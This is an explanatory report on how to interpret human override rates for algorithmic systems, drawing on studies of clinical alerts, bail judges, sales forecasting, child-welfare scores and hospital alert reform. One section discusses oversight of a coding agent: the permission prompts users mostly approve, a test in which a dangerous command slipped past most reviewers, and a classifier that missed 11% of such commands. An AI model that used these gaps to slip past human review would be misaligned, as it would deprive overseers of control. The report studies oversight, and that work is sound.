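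The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reminders were a bigger problem than a busy schedule. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts, so the link may not be causal. Repeated reminders may also be less useful, in which case ignoring them is good judgment. If the link is causal, though, one badly designed alert can make clinicians more likely to dismiss a good one.

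### Low rates: an accurate system or automatic approval

Inattention can raise or lower the override rate, depending on which response takes less effort. A hurried physician may dismiss a drug alert, which is recorded as an override. When accepting is easier, as it is for a claims officer reviewing a recommended payment, the same haste is recorded as agreement.

A low override rate can mean that a system is very accurate or that its reviewers accept outputs without enough scrutiny, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a review in which wrong machine advice increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter, and adds that experts are as susceptible as novices. Interpreting a low rate therefore requires an independent measure of the errors reviewers miss.

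An override rate is now available for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code is a generative system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before it takes certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The override rate is therefore 3%, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are harmless.

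Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a dangerous command. The testers worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

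This is a direct estimate of d, and it is very low. Real developers might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions to block. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. However, that comparison does not measure f, and a classifier that blocked every command, safe or dangerous, would have blocked 100% of the dangerous ones.

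The software developer and blogger Simon Willison agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

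The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If people exempt the outputs they find tedious to review, the override rate covers fewer and different cases than the owner may assume.

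### Changing rates and the need to split them

If the benefits office's override rate rises from 10% to 16% in a month, a change in the mix of claims could explain the whole increase, even if the owner suspects the model. Suppose reviewers override 4% of simple claims and 28% of claims from self-employed people. The overall rate is 10% when self-employed people make up a quarter of claims and 16% when they make up half, with no change in the model or the reviewers.

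The same shift can make an improvement look like a failure. If a new model version lowers the two rates to 3% and 24% just as the self-employed share reaches half, the overall rate still rises from 10% to 13.5%. An owner who compared only the monthly totals might withdraw a version that reviewers overrode less often on both kinds of claim.

Splitting override rates by case type is also useful when nothing has changed. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or users may have stronger opinions about them. The split shows where to look, but an audit would still have to find the reason. Xie, Liu and He (2026) similarly argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and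 Leadership and Governance Capacity* that software alerts and bedside-monitor alarms in hospitals need separate treatment because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

Changes in staff can move the rate too. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, but both groups accepted so few (0.9% against 0.2%) that their override rates differed by less than one percentage point. A dashboard that rounds to whole numbers would show 99% for nurse practitioners and 100% for physicians.

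A team's average override rate can hide large differences in how its members work. 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026) gives the example of a team with a 20% override rate that includes one recruiter at 0% and another at 65%. Before drawing conclusions about either recruiter, a manager should check whether the two received similar cases.

Override rates also vary by chance. A reviewer in the benefits office who handles 250 cases a month and has a long-run override rate of 10% will usually override between 16 and 34 of them. Among 40 such reviewers, about two would fall outside that range in a typical month without having done anything unusual. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for zero overrides in 250 cases.

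A gradual fall in the override rate could reflect complacency, a better model or easier cases. Kovrr treats a rate that declines as familiarity grows as evidence of automation bias. The evidence on familiarity is mixed even for alerts, where fatigue would make acceptance fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no pattern of declining acceptance over time. They also cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

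Approvals of Claude Code's actions show how hard such a trend is to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. If the company measured the later 97% the same way, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at staying within its instructions. The mix of users and the rules they set for skipping prompts may have changed too.

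People can also change the way they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops) compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users would seem to be abandoning oversight if a manager counted only rejected approval prompts, and to be getting stricter if the manager counted only interruptions.

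Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is probably true of some of them. Its model classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the beginning.

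### Flat rates when output doubles

A stable override rate can be misleading if the checking behind it has changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using generative coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

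The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

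Even so, He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. "Flat" is a little generous, since the merge rate fell from 91% to 85% and the unmerged share rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. Rejections by reviewers may not account for the whole increase, because a developer may also abandon a pull request or replace it with another.

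Even if the rejection rate really had stayed the same, the formula shows why that would not be reassuring if reviewers were looking less carefully. Suppose the share of errors that reviewers catch in System A, which has a 10% override rate, falls from 91% to 45%. For the override rate to stay at 10%, the model's error rate must have doubled to about 20%. The final error would then rise from 1.8% to 12%. The company's data do not show that this happened, but a flat merge rate cannot rule it out.

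Reverts are more informative because they happen after review and should increase if bad code is getting through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-authored code, and found no significant difference. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate is weaker evidence about damage that appears slowly. Developers may not notice a defect for months, may fix it with a new change instead of a revert, or may keep code that is hard to maintain. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and the company's AI label may be applied more often to safer changes. The company could settle the matter by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of merged pull requests from before and after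 the mandate, including those that no human had reviewed.

### "Healthy" bands

Consultants and vendors often publish a normal range for override rates. 4Spot Consulting considers 10% to 30% healthy for most AI recruiting tools. It says a rate below 10% signals that people are accepting outputs without genuine review, and a rate above 40% means the model needs significant retraining or replacement. *User override rate*, an online guide to product metrics, recommends 20% to 40%. Censinet, which writes about clinical AI, treats rates under 5% in complex tasks as a sign of automation bias. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* also uses a 5% threshold, but acknowledges that a low rate could also mean the AI is highly accurate.

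These bands contradict one another. A rate of 35% is healthy according to the metrics guide but above 4Spot Consulting's band. In an illustrative example from the guide, a content generator had a 12% override rate, which is healthy by 4Spot Consulting's standard, but an audit found factual errors in 35% of the outputs that users had left unedited.

4Spot Consulting offers no data to support its band, but it says that the right range depends on the tool and the role and that organisations should establish their own baseline. Evidence for any universal band would be hard to find, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the benefits office had a model that erred in 2% of cases and reviewers who caught every error without changing a correct payment. They would override 2% of cases, and a manager who expected at least 10% would send them for coaching. To reach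 10%, they would have to change about 800 correct payments a month, raising the final error rate from zero to 8%.

A band of override rates would deserve some trust if somebody had shown, for a particular kind of task, that teams inside it made fewer final errors than teams outside it. Until then, an office can derive an expected range from its own audits. If System A's audits keep producing similar results, its owner should expect an overall override rate of about 10%, varying randomly between roughly 9.4% and 10.6% in a month of 10,000 cases. If the rate fell to 7% one month, the owner would have good reason to pull another 200 accepted files before deciding whether the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. The owner would have to recalculate the range after a new model version or a large change in the mix of claims.

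## Do overrides make decisions better?

The benefits office can count its overrides, but it also needs to know whether claimants are better off because of them. To find out, it has to compare each final decision with what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the model. *Override performance* is the average difference across all overridden cases:

override performance = average of (model's loss − final decision's loss)

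*Loss* measures how bad a result is, such as units of forecast error or euros wrongly paid. If the average is positive, the overrides improved decisions, and if it is negative, people would have done better to accept the model's outputs.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 120, and customers then want 105. The model would have been wrong by 5 and the planner is wrong by 15, so the override adds 10 units of error. For another product, the planner cuts a forecast of 100 to 80 and customers want 85. The model would have been wrong by 15 and the planner is wrong by 5, so the override removes 10 units of error. The average effect is zero, as if the planner made no difference. But if the same pattern held across hundreds of products, the company should keep accepting the planner's cuts and start questioning the increases.

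The answer also depends on how the company defines loss. Suppose it stocks exactly what the planner forecasts, and that an unsold unit costs it one euro while a missing unit costs four. Raising the first forecast to 120 leaves 15 units unsold and costs 15 euros, but stocking 100 would have left the company five units short and cost 20 euros. The increase now saves five euros, and the cut loses five.

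Multiplying override performance by the override rate gives the total effect of review. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, similarly divide the results of assisted decisions into the outcome if everyone followed the recommendations and the gain or loss from people's deviations. In the benefits office's System A, 910 justified overrides and 90 mistaken ones remove a net 820 errors, or 0.82 per override. In System B the figure is only 0.30. Both are positive, but override performance doesn't count the errors that reviewers accept, and System B still pays 27% of claimants the wrong amount.

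### Adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasting is one of the few fields where a company can usually see how far off both the system's forecast and the human's override were. Even there, a shop that stocks 80 units when customers want 85 will record only 80 sales.

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. Statistical software produced the forecasts, and staff could adjust them. Staff at the food company adjusted 91% of its forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and adjusted about 8%.

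At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Cuts to the forecast helped much more than increases. In more than a third of the cases where the forecast was increased, sales were below the model's original figure, so any increase would have made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had banned increases and kept the cuts, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

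That figure probably exaggerates the harm somewhat, because it is based on errors as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent. But the number of times planners raised a forecast they should have lowered doesn't depend on this measure, and it suggests that they were too optimistic.

Large adjustments also improved accuracy more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a good reason to risk a big change that senior managers may notice, while many small changes only showed that the planner was doing the job.

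When the retailer's forecasters increased a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, which is higher than the most likely level of sales, so even a sensible estimate looks like a bad forecast when measured against actual sales. However, the forecasters had never defined what they were estimating, and nobody had checked whether the resulting stock levels were too high or too low.

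*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller academic account of the four companies and reports that adjustments improved accuracy in three of them. Newer evidence is less favourable. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm.

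### When an override hides the outcome

In many other fields, an override prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. If a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, nobody will know whether that person would have repaid. If the officer instead approves someone the model would have refused, the bank sees whether the borrower repays. A bank that judges its officers only by the outcomes it can see will therefore notice when they approve someone who defaults, but not when they refuse someone who would have repaid.

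The default rate among approved borrowers can be a poor guide to how many refused applicants would have defaulted, even when their scores match. Suppose officers refuse 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, and 8% of approved borrowers with the same scores default. At that rate, about eight of the 100 would have defaulted. But the officers picked out those 100 people for a reason. If they had noticed forged payslips, the true number could be 40. A bank that uses the 8% rate is assuming that the officers' judgment added nothing, so it can't use the resulting estimate to test whether the overrides helped.

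The benefits office doesn't have this problem, since an auditor can work out the correct payment from the papers whatever the reviewer decided. In such cases, expert review is a reasonable substitute for outcomes. It works less well for predictions, because an expert can't tell whether a particular borrower would have defaulted. Experts may also share the reviewers' mistaken beliefs, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers were right.

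A small randomised trial is more convincing. The bank could ignore a random tenth of its officers' strict overrides and lend the money anyway. After 1,000 such overrides, it would have about 100 outcomes to compare with the 8% default rate. The trial works only if officers don't change their behaviour once they know about it, and if the bank can afford the extra defaults. In other fields the harm would be much too great, for example if the trial meant ignoring decisions to investigate possible child abuse.

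### Two experiments with merchants

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it for mature and declining products. One plausible explanation is that newer products have little sales history for a tool to use, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is worth more.

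A later experiment found the opposite average effect. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare parts chain change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes increased profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to the web appendix, only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so new products alone probably don't account for the gain.

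The important difference may be where the merchants intervened. In the later experiment, they supplied what they knew about demand and left the algorithm to work out the stock. A merchant who overrides the final decision has to judge demand and work out the stock too. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a test with the same merchants and products under both arrangements. If the explanation is right, a reviewer in the benefits office who finds a payslip should enter the missing income and let the model recalculate the payment.

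### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who decided whether to release or detain people before trial. A statistical tool added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. No court would release defendants at random to test its judges, so the study relies on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases.

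The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The outcome measured was misconduct, meaning a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new offence.

A strict judge will usually see less misconduct because fewer defendants go free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. In this comparison, judges can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by releasing fewer of them.

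Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Random assignment helps fill this gap because every judge receives a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among people with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. Angelova and colleagues did this for many score cut-offs.

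Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random. The 90% figure also appears in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

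The method rests on three assumptions. First, assignment to judges must be as good as random after accounting for time and shift, which the defendants' recorded characteristics support. Second, the line must continue in roughly the same direction up to 100%, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Third, the judges must be trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. In many workplaces, reviewers legitimately balance several goals, and this method could make a different goal look like poor judgment.

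The data would have been nearly useless for this question without random assignment. Angelova and colleagues also calculated the possible range by assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Under those assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

These judges also had unusually little opportunity to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers who examine a patient or interview a claimant may do better. The estimates are precise enough to describe the judges as a group, but generally not to identify which individuals outperformed the algorithm, so a court could not use them to decide who should keep the power to override.

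The average result is still consistent with other research. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, in only 16 of which people with algorithmic help outperformed both the algorithm alone and unaided people.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A fault can also serve as an experiment, because researchers can later work out which outputs were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a statistical model that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the model in August 2016, a technical fault caused some of its inputs to be miscalculated, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low.

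The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but around 30% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. When the model flagged a family for "mandatory" investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags, a real but modest difference. Investigating the other 57% of mistakenly flagged families wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a family with a slightly lower score may still need a visit.

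In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. The corrected score could still be wrong about the child, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest. This supports the call workers' judgment, but the selective labels problem applies again, since nobody visited the families whose cases the call workers closed.

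The conditions were also favourable. The workers could look up the correct information in the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the score already on their screens would do as well, but they can't answer that because their data end in December 2017.

The child-welfare and bail findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Call workers partly corrected a model that had gone wrong because of bad data, while most judges failed to improve on a model that was working as intended. Reviewers could well be good at the first task and poor at the second.

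All of these studies concern statistical systems. Comparable field evidence on generative systems is hard to find, and comparing outcomes with and without an override is harder. To judge whether a clinician's edit to a drafted note helped, a hospital would need to know what would have happened if the original had gone into the record. As a practical first step, it could give both versions to experts who don't know which is which and ask them to mark errors against the recording of the consultation. That would measure accuracy, but not the effect on patients.

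### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The best reason to override a model is *private information*, meaning something relevant that the reviewer knows and the model doesn't. To test whether judges had any, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the data available to the original tool. The better judges outperformed the predicted versions of their decisions, so they were probably using something useful that wasn't in the data. The weaker judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that the extra information made their decisions worse.

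When surveyed, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, calls the evidence on private information suggestive and notes that few judges took part. In forecasting, planners seem to resemble the weaker judges. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found little sign that planners effectively used information the algorithm lacked, and planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

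*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined whether college advisers used private information, meaning information outside the data. At Georgia State University, five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students, supported by algorithmic warnings about who was at risk. The advisers chose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a schedule or seeing an instructor. The study compared students who looked alike in the data and tested whether those who received a given kind of help later had different results from those who didn't. A difference might mean that the advisers had used private information to choose whom to help.

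On this basis, about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted using such knowledge, and the advisers' notes mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. The test can't prove this, since the help itself may have changed students' results even if the advisers chose them arbitrarily. Schechtman and colleagues show that no analysis of observational data alone can settle the question. They also lacked the risk scores that the advisers had seen. Still, a system owner could run a similar test on overrides with little effort, and finding no difference would be a warning that reviewers may be adding little.

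Feedback on past results should help people learn when to override, but selective labels hide much of it from reviewers too. A judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but can never find out whether a detained defendant would have committed one. The weaker judges in the bail study became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct.

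Planners' optimism persisted even though they regularly received sales figures, whatever they had forecast. One likely cause is that nobody connected the results to the reasons for the adjustments. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded those reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing large errors without looking for someone to blame.

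Incentives can change how often people override without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct rates barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because following it makes the judge easier to defend if something goes wrong.

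A reviewer may accept an output they believe is wrong if overriding it would expose them to blame. A reviewer can also override an output they believe is right because their employer expects to see some changes, as with the planners who made small adjustments to show they were working. Neither decision is strong evidence of how well the model works.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The child-welfare workers' advantage may have come from their skill at reading the original records without a score. An organisation that wants good overrides should probably test for that skill instead of relying on seniority.

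The system's design also matters. In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different recommendation algorithms. They did best with one designed to influence only the decisions people were uncertain about, outperforming both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. The task was simulated, but the result suggests that when overrides perform poorly, it isn't always the reviewers' fault.

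### When an override is evidence of a system error

Reviewers may override an output for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a lack of time or a local rule, so the system owner should rule these out before treating an override as evidence of an error. The owner also needs to know what the reviewer was trying to achieve. If a retailer's reviewer changes a forecast to set a sensible stock level, for example, the new number will look like a bad forecast to an owner who doesn't know its purpose.

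The clearest evidence of an error is a fact anyone can check, such as the payslip in the benefits office. One override backed by such a fact shows that the output was wrong in that case, and 300 overrides with the same empty income field are good evidence of a fault in the system.

It takes many cases to judge a model's predictions. Suppose a loan officer approves someone to whom the model gave a 30% chance of default, and the borrower repays. The model wasn't necessarily wrong, since a 30% chance of default means about seven in ten such people should repay. But if officers approve 100 applicants with that score and only 12 default, instead of about 30, the difference is much too large to be chance. Either the model overestimates the risk for everyone with that score, or the officers can pick out the safer applicants. The bank could tell these explanations apart by also approving a random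 sample of applicants with the same score.

When outcomes are missing and no document settles the matter, a second opinion can help the office judge whether an override was justified. In System B, about 65% of overrides are. Suppose the office gives each overridden file to another reviewer, who sees the model's recommendation but not the first reviewer's decision. If that reviewer is equally skilled and also overrides, the chance that the model was wrong rises to about 89%. This assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Colleagues with the same training may not, so the office should still check some of these files against outside evidence.

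Where none of this is possible, the best guide is the reviewers' record on similar cases. If audits show that their overrides of a certain type are usually right, the owner can give a new override of that type considerable weight. If the reviewers resemble the typical judge in the bail study, an override gives the owner reason to look at the case again but little reason to change the model.

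## How do repeated overrides lead to changes in rules and work processes?

Hospitals have published more than most organisations about changing systems in response to overrides, mainly the alerts in their patient-record software. Most of these alerts are rule-based. The software displays a message whenever a record meets a condition that someone has written, such as a low potassium level in a patient taking a certain heart drug. An override doesn't change the rule, so the alert will keep firing on the same condition until a person edits it. The hospital studies are therefore evidence of how organisations respond to overrides, not of how models learn from them, and retraining a model raises additional problems.

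### Choosing which rules to examine

A large hospital has more alerts than anyone can review one at a time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, dealt with this problem. The team looked at about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which break into a user's work, between January and June 2023, leaving out warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies.

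Eleven of the 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, so the clinic could look into these overrides by reviewing fewer than 1% of its alerts. Eight of the eleven had a steady trend and an average override rate of 95.0%. The other three had risen sharply during the six months and had a rate of 95.3%. The remaining alerts averaged 74.9%. Staff overrode the most frequent alert, a reminder to check which medicines a patient was taking before admission, 299,523 times, or about 1,650 times a day.

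The team took the list to an existing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, analysts and managers, who discussed it in one session. The panel suggested a likely cause for most of the steady alerts. The medicines reminder appeared when physicians opened the medicines list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list triggered a suicide risk alert, even if the patient had come in for something else. Four of the eight steady alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulatory requirements. The panel gave quick expert opinions without precise details, but these helped the team decide where to look next.

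Counting overrides identifies the alerts that interrupt people most often, which aren't necessarily the ones that are wrong most often. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues looked for faulty rules at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, by reading the comments clinicians typed when they overrode alerts. Of 282 rules that had fired over almost two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these 120 rules, one researcher checked up to 50 comments against the patients' charts and the rule's stated logic, and a second researcher reviewed the conclusions.

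They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement because they didn't account for something important in the chart. Together these made up 62.5% of the rules examined and 26.6% of all the rules in use. A single alert that contradicted a rule's own logic was enough to class it as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked nearly all the time. But some of the other 162 rules, which had too few comments to examine, were probably faulty too.

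Aaron and colleagues then tried to rank the 120 rules so that the faulty ones came first. Ranking them by how often an alert drew a comment put only eight faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the 12 or so expected from a random order. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 there. A text classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, too small a gain to justify the labelling. An organisation with little time could start with the rules that annoy people most, using a list of words to find them.

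### Finding the cause

One of Mayo's three rising alerts warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of the total. The expert panel was unfamiliar with the alert, so the team set up two smaller groups to investigate.

The technical group examined the alert's triggers, frequency and recipients. It found no error in the logic and no change to the alert during the period. The second group, which included clinicians from the affected site and managers, asked why people were overriding it and found several causes:

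- Around the time of the rise, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 and had begun requiring them only around high-risk patients.
- The alert's designers had meant it to give infection-control administrators a list of patients to follow up. A later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors as well.
- Nurses at the site thought that checking isolation precautions was outside their role, and many were new because of high staff turnover.
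- The site's patients and infection protocols were more complex than those elsewhere.

Al Wahsh and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributed. The masking policy fits the timing best, because the alert itself had not changed. But the policy applied to the whole organisation, so it can't explain on its own why one site stood out. The local conditions there probably explain the difference.

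Mayo's dashboards showed the rise but not the reason, because they contained only how many alerts fired, where, and who received them. A decision about masks is in a policy document, and a nurse's opinion about whose job something is may not be written down anywhere. An analyst with only the dashboards might have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent fault in a rule.

Override comments can help investigators find a fault in a rule or its data faster. One of the Partners rules warned doctors if a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent test. Doctors objected that the level was normal, and one wrote "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The investigators found that the alert was set off by text that sometimes appeared in the potassium field, such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample. After the hospital group changed the rule to require a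 number, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

It also helps when feedback quickly reaches the people who can change the rule. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* describes links that two hospital groups, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, placed inside their alerts. Clinicians click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and can type a comment, which goes straight to the team responsible for alerts. At one of the two, while an information document was being prepared, someone set a warning for anaesthetists about a class of antidepressants to fire for every adult so that it would be easier to get a screenshot. This version reached the live system by accident, and complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team corrected the rule within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears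 in about 1.5 encounters a day.

Frowning faces without comments didn't help, because the teams couldn't tell what had annoyed the person. The links also drew only 2,639 comments over the study period, compared with 623,270 in the ordinary override boxes. Most of what clinicians write is therefore still in the override comments, where a complaint about a fault may be mixed in with thousands of notes about individual patients.

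Language models can help with that volume. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to group the reasons for refusing an alert and to list three to five of the original comments under each, so that a reader could check the grouping. One alert prompted clinicians to order a particular clotting test for patients on heparin, a blood thinner. According to the summary, some clinicians were monitoring those patients with a different test. If the hospital considers that test adequate, the remedy is to make the rule recognise it.

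For alerts with more than 500 comments, Liu and colleagues gave the model a random sample of 500. A fault that only two or three people had noticed could easily be missing from that sample. The five experts also judged whether a summary would help them improve an alert, but nobody has yet shown that alerts improve faster with summaries. For now, it seems sensible to use summaries for the common complaints and a separate search for the rare, angry ones.

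### Getting a change approved and made

Even a well-understood fault needs someone with time to work on it. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme through which Vanderbilt University Medical Center recruited clinicians to do this work. The centre had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time, or 9.1% of the time when counting only alerts that interrupted them.

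In two rounds of about three months each in 2020, 24 volunteers chose alerts and reviewed each one in ten steps. They studied the alert's rule, acceptance figures and history, then looked at individual cases and comments and contacted the people who received the alert most often. After checking the clinical evidence, they asked whether the alert should exist before considering how to improve it. They discussed proposed changes with clinical leaders, tested them outside the live system, and evaluated the results after release.

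The volunteers could not approve their own changes. According to VUMC (2022), the centre's news service, the programme's sponsors decided on recommendations or forwarded them to the relevant clinical governance committee. McCoy and colleagues report that approval was usually quick because the proposals came with a standard analysis.

This separation was useful because Clickbusters was also a competition, with "golden mouse" trophies, gift cards and a prize for removing the most clicks. The easiest way to win that prize is to switch off an alert that fires often, whether or not patients need it. The results suggest most volunteers were more careful than that. Of the 84 alerts reviewed, they left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off ten.

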